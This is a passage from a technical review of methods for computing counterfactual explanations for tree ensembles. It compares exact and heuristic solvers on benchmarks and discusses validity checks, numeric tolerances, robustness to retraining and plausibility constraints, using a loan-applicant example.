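|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 (15%) | 1.0 (41%) |
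| FICO | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 (17%) | 1.0 (63%) |
| Diabetes | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 (1%) | 3.2 (79%) |
| Seeds | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 (1%) | 1.9 (79%) |
| Breast cancer | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 (2%) | 1.6 (93%) |

The ratios for DiCE and Feature Tweaking leave out the failures. On the FICO data, Feature Tweaking found no answer for almost two thirds of the queries, so its apparently perfect ratio covers only the rest. Changing the input to flip one tree often isn't enough to flip a forest of 100. DiCE's distances are large partly because it aims for a varied set of answers rather than the closest one. Khouna and colleagues had to write their own version of LIRE, but their ratio of 2.3 for breast cancer is close to the 2.1 from Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's experiments.

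On COMPAS and FICO, the valid answers are close to the minimum, probably because the features have so few possible values that a successful search is likely to find the best answer. But DiCE failed most often on these two datasets. The large distances occur on the other three, whose features are numeric or have many levels.

### Speed, realism and uneven errors

Heuristics vary widely in speed, which is the usual argument for using them. LIRE took 0.5 to 24 seconds to produce 1,000 answers. DiCE took 866 to 1,951 seconds, longer than the map on every dataset, even counting the map's preparation time. EECE slows down as the forest grows. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the FICO data, it took over two hours to prepare and 6.7 seconds per query, while the full map took 11 seconds to prepare and 7 milliseconds per query.

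The other argument, from Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, is that LIRE's answers are more likely to resemble real cases because live regions contain data. In one of their examples, LIRE turns a handwritten 1 into a 4 by adding a horizontal stroke, while a closer counterfactual outside the live regions looks less like a 4. They therefore see LIRE as an exact solution to a different problem, in which the answer has to be in a region with data.

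LIRE doesn't guarantee a realistic answer, though aiming for one is reasonable. It returns the point in the region nearest the source, which can be far from the record inside that region. In the loan example, it returns (5, 3), although the only person in the region is at (7, 2.8). The evidence for realism is also limited to a handful of images.

Exact solvers can require realistic answers without giving up exactness. In their comparison of solvers, Khouna and colleagues imposed this requirement with an isolation forest, which flags a point as an outlier if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the data. Without the requirement, only 18% of CPCF's optimal answers on the seeds data passed the outlier test, compared with 96% on the Adult data. With it, all of them passed, but the median time rose from 1.6 to 18.5 seconds on seeds and from 4.6 to 10.9 seconds on Adult.

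The strongest reason to prefer an exact method is that the errors of heuristics differ from one person to the next. Khouna and colleagues list the answers for four breast tissue samples, whose features are measured in whole steps from 1 to 10. These are the total numbers of steps changed:

| Sample | Minimum | EECE | LIRE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
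| 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 22 |

LIRE's answer is 25% too far for sample 1 and six times too far for sample 2. It also reverses the order of samples 1 and 3, so the one closer to the boundary appears further away. If these were loan applicants, the bank would tell the one who needed the smaller change that they needed the larger one. A few people could get very bad advice even if the average ratio were close to 1.

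Four samples are too few to show how common this is, and we can't tell from the published averages whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as women or older applicants. With exact search, two people may still need changes of different sizes, but the difference comes from the forest and the chosen measure of change, which an auditor can examine, rather than from chance in the search.

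An exact method is therefore the better choice when people will act on the answers or an auditor will compare them. When there are only a few queries, or the bank retrains the forest often, it makes sense to solve each query from scratch. For many queries on a forest with few features, a map is better, and the budgeted version is worth trying first if most features are numeric. Heuristics are the better choice when exact methods can't finish, as with hundreds of features, very deep trees or large oblique forests. They are also good enough for a first suggestion that a person will then adjust. EECE usually gets closer to the minimum than LIRE, but LIRE scales better.

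Khouna and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, answering most queries from prepared data and running a full exact search only for the difficult ones. The budgeted map already identifies the difficult queries, which are those closer to an unresolved region than to the best certified box.

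## Checking that the answer is valid and usable

An exact search works on a mathematical description of the tree, while the bank's decisions come from a program. Their predictions are most likely to differ at the edge of a leaf region, where the optimal answer lies. The first check is whether the deployed model gives the new class, since the answer is useless if it doesn't. The remaining checks are whether the change is minimal, whether the new class holds beyond one exact point, and whether the changed input is realistic.

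### Running the answer through the deployed model

Under squared ℓ2, clamping moves the applicant at (4, 4) to (5, 3). The bank refuses them there, because at that income the debt must be strictly below 3. It also refuses the ℓ1 answer, (4, 2.5), although the arithmetic is correct in both cases. With an income of 5, the bank approves debts of 2.9, 2.99 and 2.999, each closer to (4, 4) than the last, and there is no largest number below 3. The squared distance can get as close to 2 as we like without reaching it, so strictly speaking this applicant has no optimal counterfactual.

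If the failed answers all lie on thresholds, that is probably why they fail. If they are scattered, the search and the deployed model may be using different inputs, for example dollars in one and units of $10,000 in the other. The check should use the numbers the applicant will see, after any rounding for display.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest replacing the leaf's constraints h(x) ≥ 0 with h(x) ≥ ε, where h(x) lists the left-hand sides of all the inequalities on the path to the leaf. If the leaf is a box, this moves every side inward by ε. They solve the problem with ε = 0, then raise ε in steps, starting each search from the previous solution. The applicant can then choose how large a margin to qualify by.

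These are the optimal answers for the loan applicant with a margin on every side:

| Margin ε | ℓ1 answer | ℓ1 cost | Squared ℓ2 answer | Squared ℓ2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (refused) | (4, 2.5) | 1.5 | (5, 3) | 2 |
| 0.01, or $100 | (4, 2.49) | 1.51 | (5.01, 2.99) | 2.04 |
| 0.1, or $1,000 | (4, 2.4) | 1.6 | (5.1, 2.9) | 2.42 |
| 0.3, or $3,000 | (4, 2.2) | 1.8 | (4, 2.2) | 3.24 |

In the last row, the squared ℓ2 answer is in a different leaf. Reaching the lower right rectangle means crossing two thresholds, each by the margin, so above a margin of about 0.207, changing only the debt gives a smaller squared ℓ2 distance. A program that finds the best leaf without a margin and then moves the answer inward would miss this change of leaf.

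A large margin can also exclude valid answers. For example, an approved strip for incomes between 4.300 and 4.301 disappears from the search once the margin exceeds 0.0005. The answer is then optimal only among those that leave the required margin. A margin can also be unnecessary where two approved leaves meet, because crossing that edge doesn't change the decision.

### Thresholds, rounding and solver tolerances

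Whether a value exactly on a threshold passes the test depends on the software. Khouna and colleagues had to use different intervals for two popular libraries. In scikit-learn's random forests, a value equal to the threshold belongs to the lower interval, and in XGBoost it belongs to the upper one. The loan tree follows XGBoost's convention. If the bank rebuilt it with the same thresholds under scikit-learn's convention, some decisions would change:

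| Income, debt | XGBoost's convention | scikit-learn's convention |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2.5) | refuse | approve |
| (5, 3) | refuse | refuse |
| (5, 2.9) | approve | refuse |
| (5.1, 3) | refuse | approve |

The applicant at (5, 3) fails under both conventions. Under XGBoost's, their debt is too high for the right-hand branch, and under scikit-learn's, their income is too low to reach that branch. A margin on every side avoids the problem, since the conventions differ only for values exactly on a threshold.

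The margin also has to be large enough that rounding doesn't remove it. Both libraries convert a forest's inputs to 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Just below one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a test requires a debt below $1,000,000 and the search returns $999,999.99, the conversion rounds it up to $1,000,000 and the test fails. A one-cent margin is too small for this debt, though it would be enough for a debt of $30,000. The safest approach is to convert the answer to the model's number format before checking it.

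Solvers add small errors of their own, because they accept a constraint as satisfied if it fails by less than some tolerance. Suppose a mixed-integer program uses a 0/1 variable z to express "if z = 1, debt is at most 2.5". A common way to write this is

debt ≤ 2.5 + M(1 − z),

where M is a number large enough to remove the limit when z = 0. With M = 1,000, a solver that accepts 0.99999 as a whole number can return a debt of 2.51, which is $100 too high. Any margin should therefore be larger than the error that the tolerances allow.

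In their comparison of exact solvers, Khouna and colleagues set OCEAN's tolerances for constraints and whole numbers to 10⁻⁹. They also reduced the prediction margin, the amount by which the target class's score must exceed every other class's, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷. This margin prevents ties between classes but doesn't keep feature values away from thresholds, so a forest may need a second margin for that.

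CPCF used the same prediction margin. It works with whole numbers, so it multiplies the scores by 10⁹ and rounds them, which changes each score by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Khouna and colleagues consider this error negligible. But if the program rounds each leaf's score before adding them, the errors over 100 trees and two classes could in theory reach 10⁻⁷, the size of the margin. This is very unlikely because rounding errors mostly cancel, but checking the answer against the real model takes very little compute.

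Ignatiev and colleagues followed this practice when they compared counterfactual tools. They ran every returned point through the original model and counted only those for which the prediction flipped. They also required each value to be within the range seen in the data.

### Checking that the change is minimal

A valid answer is optimal if its objective value equals the solver's lower bound. In practice, solvers stop when the gap between the two is within a set tolerance, so "optimal" in a solver's log means optimal to within that tolerance.

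The gap is easy to misread in two cases. With squared ℓ2, it measures squared distance, so an answer at 2.42 with a lower bound of 2.2 is at most 10% above the minimum in squared distance but only about 5% in distance. If the program uses a margin, the lower bound applies only to answers with that margin. For a single tree, solving again with no margin (ε = 0) gives a bound that covers every counterfactual. With a margin of 0.01, the loan applicant's answer has an ℓ1 distance of 1.51, and the bound at ε = 0 is 1.5, so no counterfactual can save the applicant more than $100 compared with this answer.

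If a solver reports that no counterfactual exists, it's worth searching the stored data for a record that meets every constraint and that the model puts in the target class. Finding one proves that the solver or its input is wrong. Finding a valid counterfactual by any other method also proves this if it requires a smaller change than the reported minimum.

None of this shows that the search program itself is correct. For that, one can compare it with a much simpler program on small trees. The following test works for axis-aligned trees and forests with numeric features and a cost that adds up over features:

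```
for each feature d:
    values_d ← source_d
    for each threshold η that the model uses for d:
        add η − ε, η and η + ε to values_d
best ← ∞
for each combination x of these values:
    if model(x) = target class:
        best ← min(best, E(x; source))
```

The test calls the model's prediction function and does not inspect the leaves, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake made in the search. It tries values on and beside each threshold, so it works whether the tree sends a value equal to the threshold left or right. The offset ε must be smaller than the narrowest gap between two thresholds of the same feature, and large enough that a value ε away from a threshold still differs from it after conversion to 32 bits.

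For the loan applicant with ε = 0.01, brute force tries four incomes and seven debts, or 28 combinations. The best has an ℓ1 cost of 1.51, at (4, 2.49). Under squared ℓ2, the best is (5, 2.99), at a cost of 2.0201. This is below the 2.04 in the table of margins because an income of exactly 5 already passes the root test and needs no margin. A search that puts a margin on every side should match the brute-force result only to within that difference.

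With three features and five thresholds each, the test tries 4,096 combinations, but with ten features it would try about a trillion, so it's better to generate thousands of small random trees than one large one. Useful cases are those that tend to break programs, such as a source exactly on a threshold, a path that tests the same feature twice, a very narrow leaf, or a target class that no leaf predicts.

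The comparison should use distances, not the answers, because several inputs can be equally close. CPCF and OCEAN both solve the problem exactly, but in Khouna and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that passed an outlier test differed slightly between them on five of ten datasets. On breast cancer, it was 22% for CPCF and 26% for OCEAN. The two solvers probably returned different inputs that were equally close.

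For oblique trees, a grid search can refute a claimed minimum by finding a valid point that needs a smaller change, but it can't confirm the minimum because the best point may fall between grid points. A better test is to solve the problem separately for every target leaf and check each solution against the optimality conditions for its leaf.

### Extending the guarantee to a region

Checking one point confirms the prediction only for that exact input, and an applicant's other features may have changed by the time they reapply. Amgoud and Cooper call a counterfactual weakly valid if making the change to the original input flips the prediction, and strongly valid if every input with the new values has a different class from the original input.

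There is a proof that no method can always return a strongly valid explanation that lists only new values. Suppose a model approves people who hold exactly one of two credit cards, and an applicant holds neither. Getting the first card changes the decision only if the applicant doesn't also get the second, because the model refuses people who hold both. Any useful explanation must therefore also list what has to stay the same.

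Ignatiev and colleagues include this information in what they call a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It specifies which features take new values, which keep their source values, and which can take any value. The model gives the new class to every input that fits this description.

Their method has two stages:

1. It starts with every feature allowed to change and goes through them one at a time. If the model can still reach another class with a feature fixed at its source value, the method fixes it. The features that remain must change, and the solver supplies new values for them.
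2. It then releases each unchanged feature in turn if the remaining fixed values still guarantee the new class, as in the search for a sufficient reason. The others keep their source values.

Each test requires a solver to prove whether a certain kind of input exists. The second stage can skip the changed features because Ignatiev and colleagues prove that none of them could be released.

For the loan applicant, the first stage fixes income at 4, since lowering the debt is enough. It can't fix debt at 4, because the bank rejects applicants with that debt at any income. If the solver chooses a debt of 2.4, the second stage finds that income can take any value, because the bank approves applicants with that debt at every income. The applicant learns that a debt of $24,000 is enough even if they lose their job.

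The closest answer under squared ℓ2, (5, 2.99), gives no such protection, because approval there depends on both features and a small pay cut would lead to a refusal. The point (4, 2.49) has the same margin for debt and is only about 6% further away in ℓ2 distance, and approval there doesn't depend on income. An applicant with an insecure job should probably prefer it.

The method doesn't minimise distance, so another set of changes might be smaller or easier to make. One can instead start from an exact optimum and run only the second stage. Ignatiev and colleagues ran that stage on points from other tools and found that the resulting guarantee often held without some of the changes. On XGBoost models, it left out at least one changed feature for 22.6% of DiCE's points and 99.2% of those from the method of Wachter and colleagues.

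If the measure of change is a sum over features and no constraint links them, a true optimum should never include a changed feature whose value doesn't affect the new class. The new class would also hold at that feature's source value, so undoing the change would give a counterfactual with a smaller total change. The second stage therefore also tests minimality, although passing it doesn't prove that an answer is optimal.

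The XGBoost models from the comparison of tools had 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. The method finished on every prediction from these models, taking 2.1 seconds on average, with a median of half a second. On average, 58.3% of the features were free, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered a single point. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every input tied for the fewest changed features. This reached a five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases, and one completed list had 17,697 entries.

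These explanations treat each unchanged feature as either fixed or completely free, so they don't show how far an applicant's income can fall, which the applicant may want to know. For a single axis-aligned tree, the leaf's box gives this limit. The lower right rectangle, for example, guarantees approval as long as income stays at 5 or more and debt stays below 3.

Some methods suggest changes that are only likely to flip the prediction. For example, *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) uses random forests to learn simple rules that, with high probability, change the decision for one person or a group. These rules may be enough for general advice, but they don't guarantee the outcome for every input that fits them.

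### Surviving a retrained model

Banks update their models, so the applicant may face a new tree. If retraining moves the debt threshold from 2.5 to 2.4, an answer of 2.49 fails while an answer of 2.2 still works.

Even a tiny change to the training data can invalidate a counterfactual. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) trained an XGBoost model on German credit data, then removed one record and retrained it. The retrained model still assigned the target class to only 72.9% of Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals and 72.8% of those from FOCUS, compared with 92.5% of stored records from the target class.

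These methods aren't exact, so their failures might have come from poor search. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, removed that possibility by computing exact minima with OCEAN. They trained random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, then trained new forests on exactly the same data. Only the random choices made during training differed. These are the shares of counterfactuals that remained valid:

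| Dataset | Still valid |
|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% |
| Phishing websites | 80% |
| Adult | 62% |
| Student grades | 39% |
| German credit | 35% |
| Online news | 32% |
| Credit card default | 27% |
| Spam email | 17% |

In their explanation, each new tree votes for the target class at a single input x with some probability p, independently of the other trees, so the number of votes among N trees follows a binomial distribution. If p is exactly one half, a new forest with any odd number of trees assigns x to the target class half the time, so adding trees doesn't help an answer that only just wins the vote.

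Most of the results in the table are worse than 50%. The search picks the closest point where the original forest gives enough votes, which tends to be a point where chance pushed the vote up. The true p there is often below one half. Forel and colleagues conclude that such answers explain training noise more than the forest's real behaviour.

Their remedy is to require more than a bare majority of the votes. For a 90% chance of approval by a new forest of 100 trees, p must be about 0.57, so the search requires at least 57 votes. For a 99% chance, it requires 62. With 400 trees, about 53% of the votes is enough for a 90% chance. This changes only one number in the exact model, so the type of problem stays the same.

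The original forest's votes are only an estimate of p. Requiring 57 votes worked well on seven of the eight datasets, but the spam email dataset needed a further allowance for error in that estimate. The method also assumes the trees are trained independently, which is true of random forests but not of boosted models such as XGBoost.

Suppose the bank with three voting stumps requires all three votes instead of two. The applicant at (4, 4) must then reach an income of 5 and a debt below 2.5, which raises the ℓ1 distance from 1.5 to 2.5. This is an extreme case because there are only three trees. Forel and colleagues report that, in their experiments, a large gain in robustness required only a small increase in distance, and they suggest aiming for an 80% chance as a reasonable compromise.

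RobX, a method for boosted models by Dutta and colleagues, draws 1,000 random points around a candidate and calculates the average model score minus the standard deviation of the scores. A candidate passes if this number is above a chosen cutoff, which should mean that the score is high and fairly steady throughout the neighbourhood. If a candidate fails, RobX moves it step by step toward nearby stored records that pass, until it passes too.

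Dutta and colleagues tested this on the FICO credit data with a larger change, training one model on half the data and the next on the other half. Only 18.7% of Feature Tweaking's answers stayed valid, and RobX raised this to 100%. But the average ℓ1 distance rose about eightfold, from 0.19 to 1.55, so their description of the increase as slight is hard to accept. On the German data, the distance rose from 0.13 to 2.17, and validity reached only 92.6%.

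They also tried simply requiring a higher score from the original model. These are the FICO results for FOCUS with ℓ1 distance. The last column, calculated from their average outlier scores, gives the share of answers that a standard outlier test accepted as typical of the data.

| Requirement | Distance | Still valid | Typical of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 0.21 | 29.5% | 68% |
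| Score above 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2% | about 50% |
| Score above 0.75 | 1.13 | 98.9% | 34% |
| Score above 0.8 | 2.11 | 100% | 15% |
| RobX, starting from 0.5 | 1.52 | 100% | about 96% |

Requiring a score of 0.7 gives most of the robustness at well under half of RobX's distance. Gaining the remaining few percentage points adds a lot of distance, and the answers become less typical as the required score rises. RobX is more attractive if realism also matters.

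A guarantee against every possible new model is out of reach. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any forest there is another that rejects all of its counterfactuals for a given dataset. They do bound the probability of failure for stored records that pass their test, at

V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²),

where τ is the cutoff and V is the largest standard deviation of a new model's score at such a record. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the bound is 20%. It relies on assumptions about how retraining changes the scores, and nobody knows V in advance.

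A single tree has no vote share to raise, but one can train a few hundred trees on random resamples of the data and count how many predict the desired class for the answer. If too few do, a larger margin from the split thresholds may help. The count estimates the effect of ordinary retraining, not of a new lending policy or a recession.

The bank could also promise to honour its earlier advice. Dutta and colleagues object that the bank would have to store every past counterfactual and might approve one applicant while refusing another who is almost identical. Storage seems a minor problem, since banks keep records of their decisions anyway. The unequal treatment is a real drawback, but a promise with an expiry date might still be fairer than advice that stops working without warning.

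### Requiring a realistic input

The closest counterfactual can be a combination of values that hardly anyone has. Parmentier and Vidal point out that forests make fairly arbitrary decisions where there is little data, and an exact search will return a point in such a region if it is the closest. They were the first to rule these regions out with an isolation forest.

The trees of an isolation forest split the data at random, and outliers end up alone after a few splits, so the average depth an input reaches measures how typical it is.

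Khouna and colleagues train a separate isolation forest on the records of each target class. If a leaf still contains m records, they add to its depth the expected number of further splits needed to separate them. For m above 2 this is approximately

c(m) = 2 ln(m − 1) + 1.154 − 2(m − 1)/m.

The counterfactual must have an average depth of at least H_min across the random trees, where H_min is set so that 10% of the training records would fail. Each leaf's depth is adjusted for the number of records in it, so a leaf at depth 4 with ten records counts as about 7.7 levels deep. Although the usual outlier score is an exponential function of the average depth, limiting the score is equivalent to limiting the depth, which gives a linear constraint on the leaves the input reaches. The solver can therefore treat the random trees in the same way as the forest's own.

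With the constraint, all of CPCF's answers passed the test by construction, compared with 18% to 96% without it. Across the ten datasets, the constraint raised CPCF's median time to between 9.3 and 43.4 seconds and OCEAN's to between 26 and 132 seconds.

The constraint also moves the answers farther from the original input. Parmentier and Vidal measured this in 2021 with 20 applicants or other cases per dataset. The last column shows CPCF's result from the 2026 study for comparison.

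| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint, 2021 | Cost without it | Cost with it | Plausible without the constraint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 | 70% |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 | 68% |
| COMPAS | 25% | 0.12 | 0.57 | 82% |
| Phishing websites | 35% | 0.78 | 2.40 | 80% |
| Student grades | 40% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 90% |
| Adult | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 96% |
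| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Spam email | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |

On the credit card data, a plausible answer was almost 19 times as far away as the closest one. Parmentier and Vidal don't regard this as a real trade-off, because an unrealistic target may not help anyone. That is a good argument when the answer is meant as advice, but an auditor who wants to know how small a change can flip the prediction still needs the unconstrained minimum.

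The two plausibility columns differ a lot, even though both studies used isolation forests and set the cutoff to exclude 10% of the training records. The earlier study used the plain depth of each leaf, always aimed for the same class, and didn't let age fall or sex change. The later one corrected the depths, allowed any other class as the target, dropped the restrictions on age and sex, and searched more cases. Whether an answer counts as plausible evidently depends on the details of the test, so a percentage means little without them.

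Realistic answers aren't necessarily robust, since a point can be typical of approved applicants and still be approved by a single tree's vote. Forel and colleagues found that using isolation forests substantially increased the distance without making the answers robust to retraining.

A good isolation forest score also doesn't show that a person can make the change, because the score depends only on the changed input, not on the source. A 30-year-old with a high income and little debt may be a very typical approved applicant, but a 60-year-old can't become 30. Parmentier and Vidal therefore keep plausibility separate from actionability, which concerns the path from the source to the counterfactual. The search needs explicit constraints on what this particular person can change, and even these don't capture how one change in a person's life causes others.

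The test can also reject inputs that are possible. With the 10% setting, it classes a tenth of the real training records in the target class as outliers. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is exceptionally good at everything. Such a person is unusual, but most models would approve them. For people with uncommon combinations of features, such as an older student or a recent immigrant with a high income, the constraint may remove the closest answer and produce one that fits a more common profile. If the constrained answer is much further away, it is worth showing both and asking the applicant which one they could carry out.
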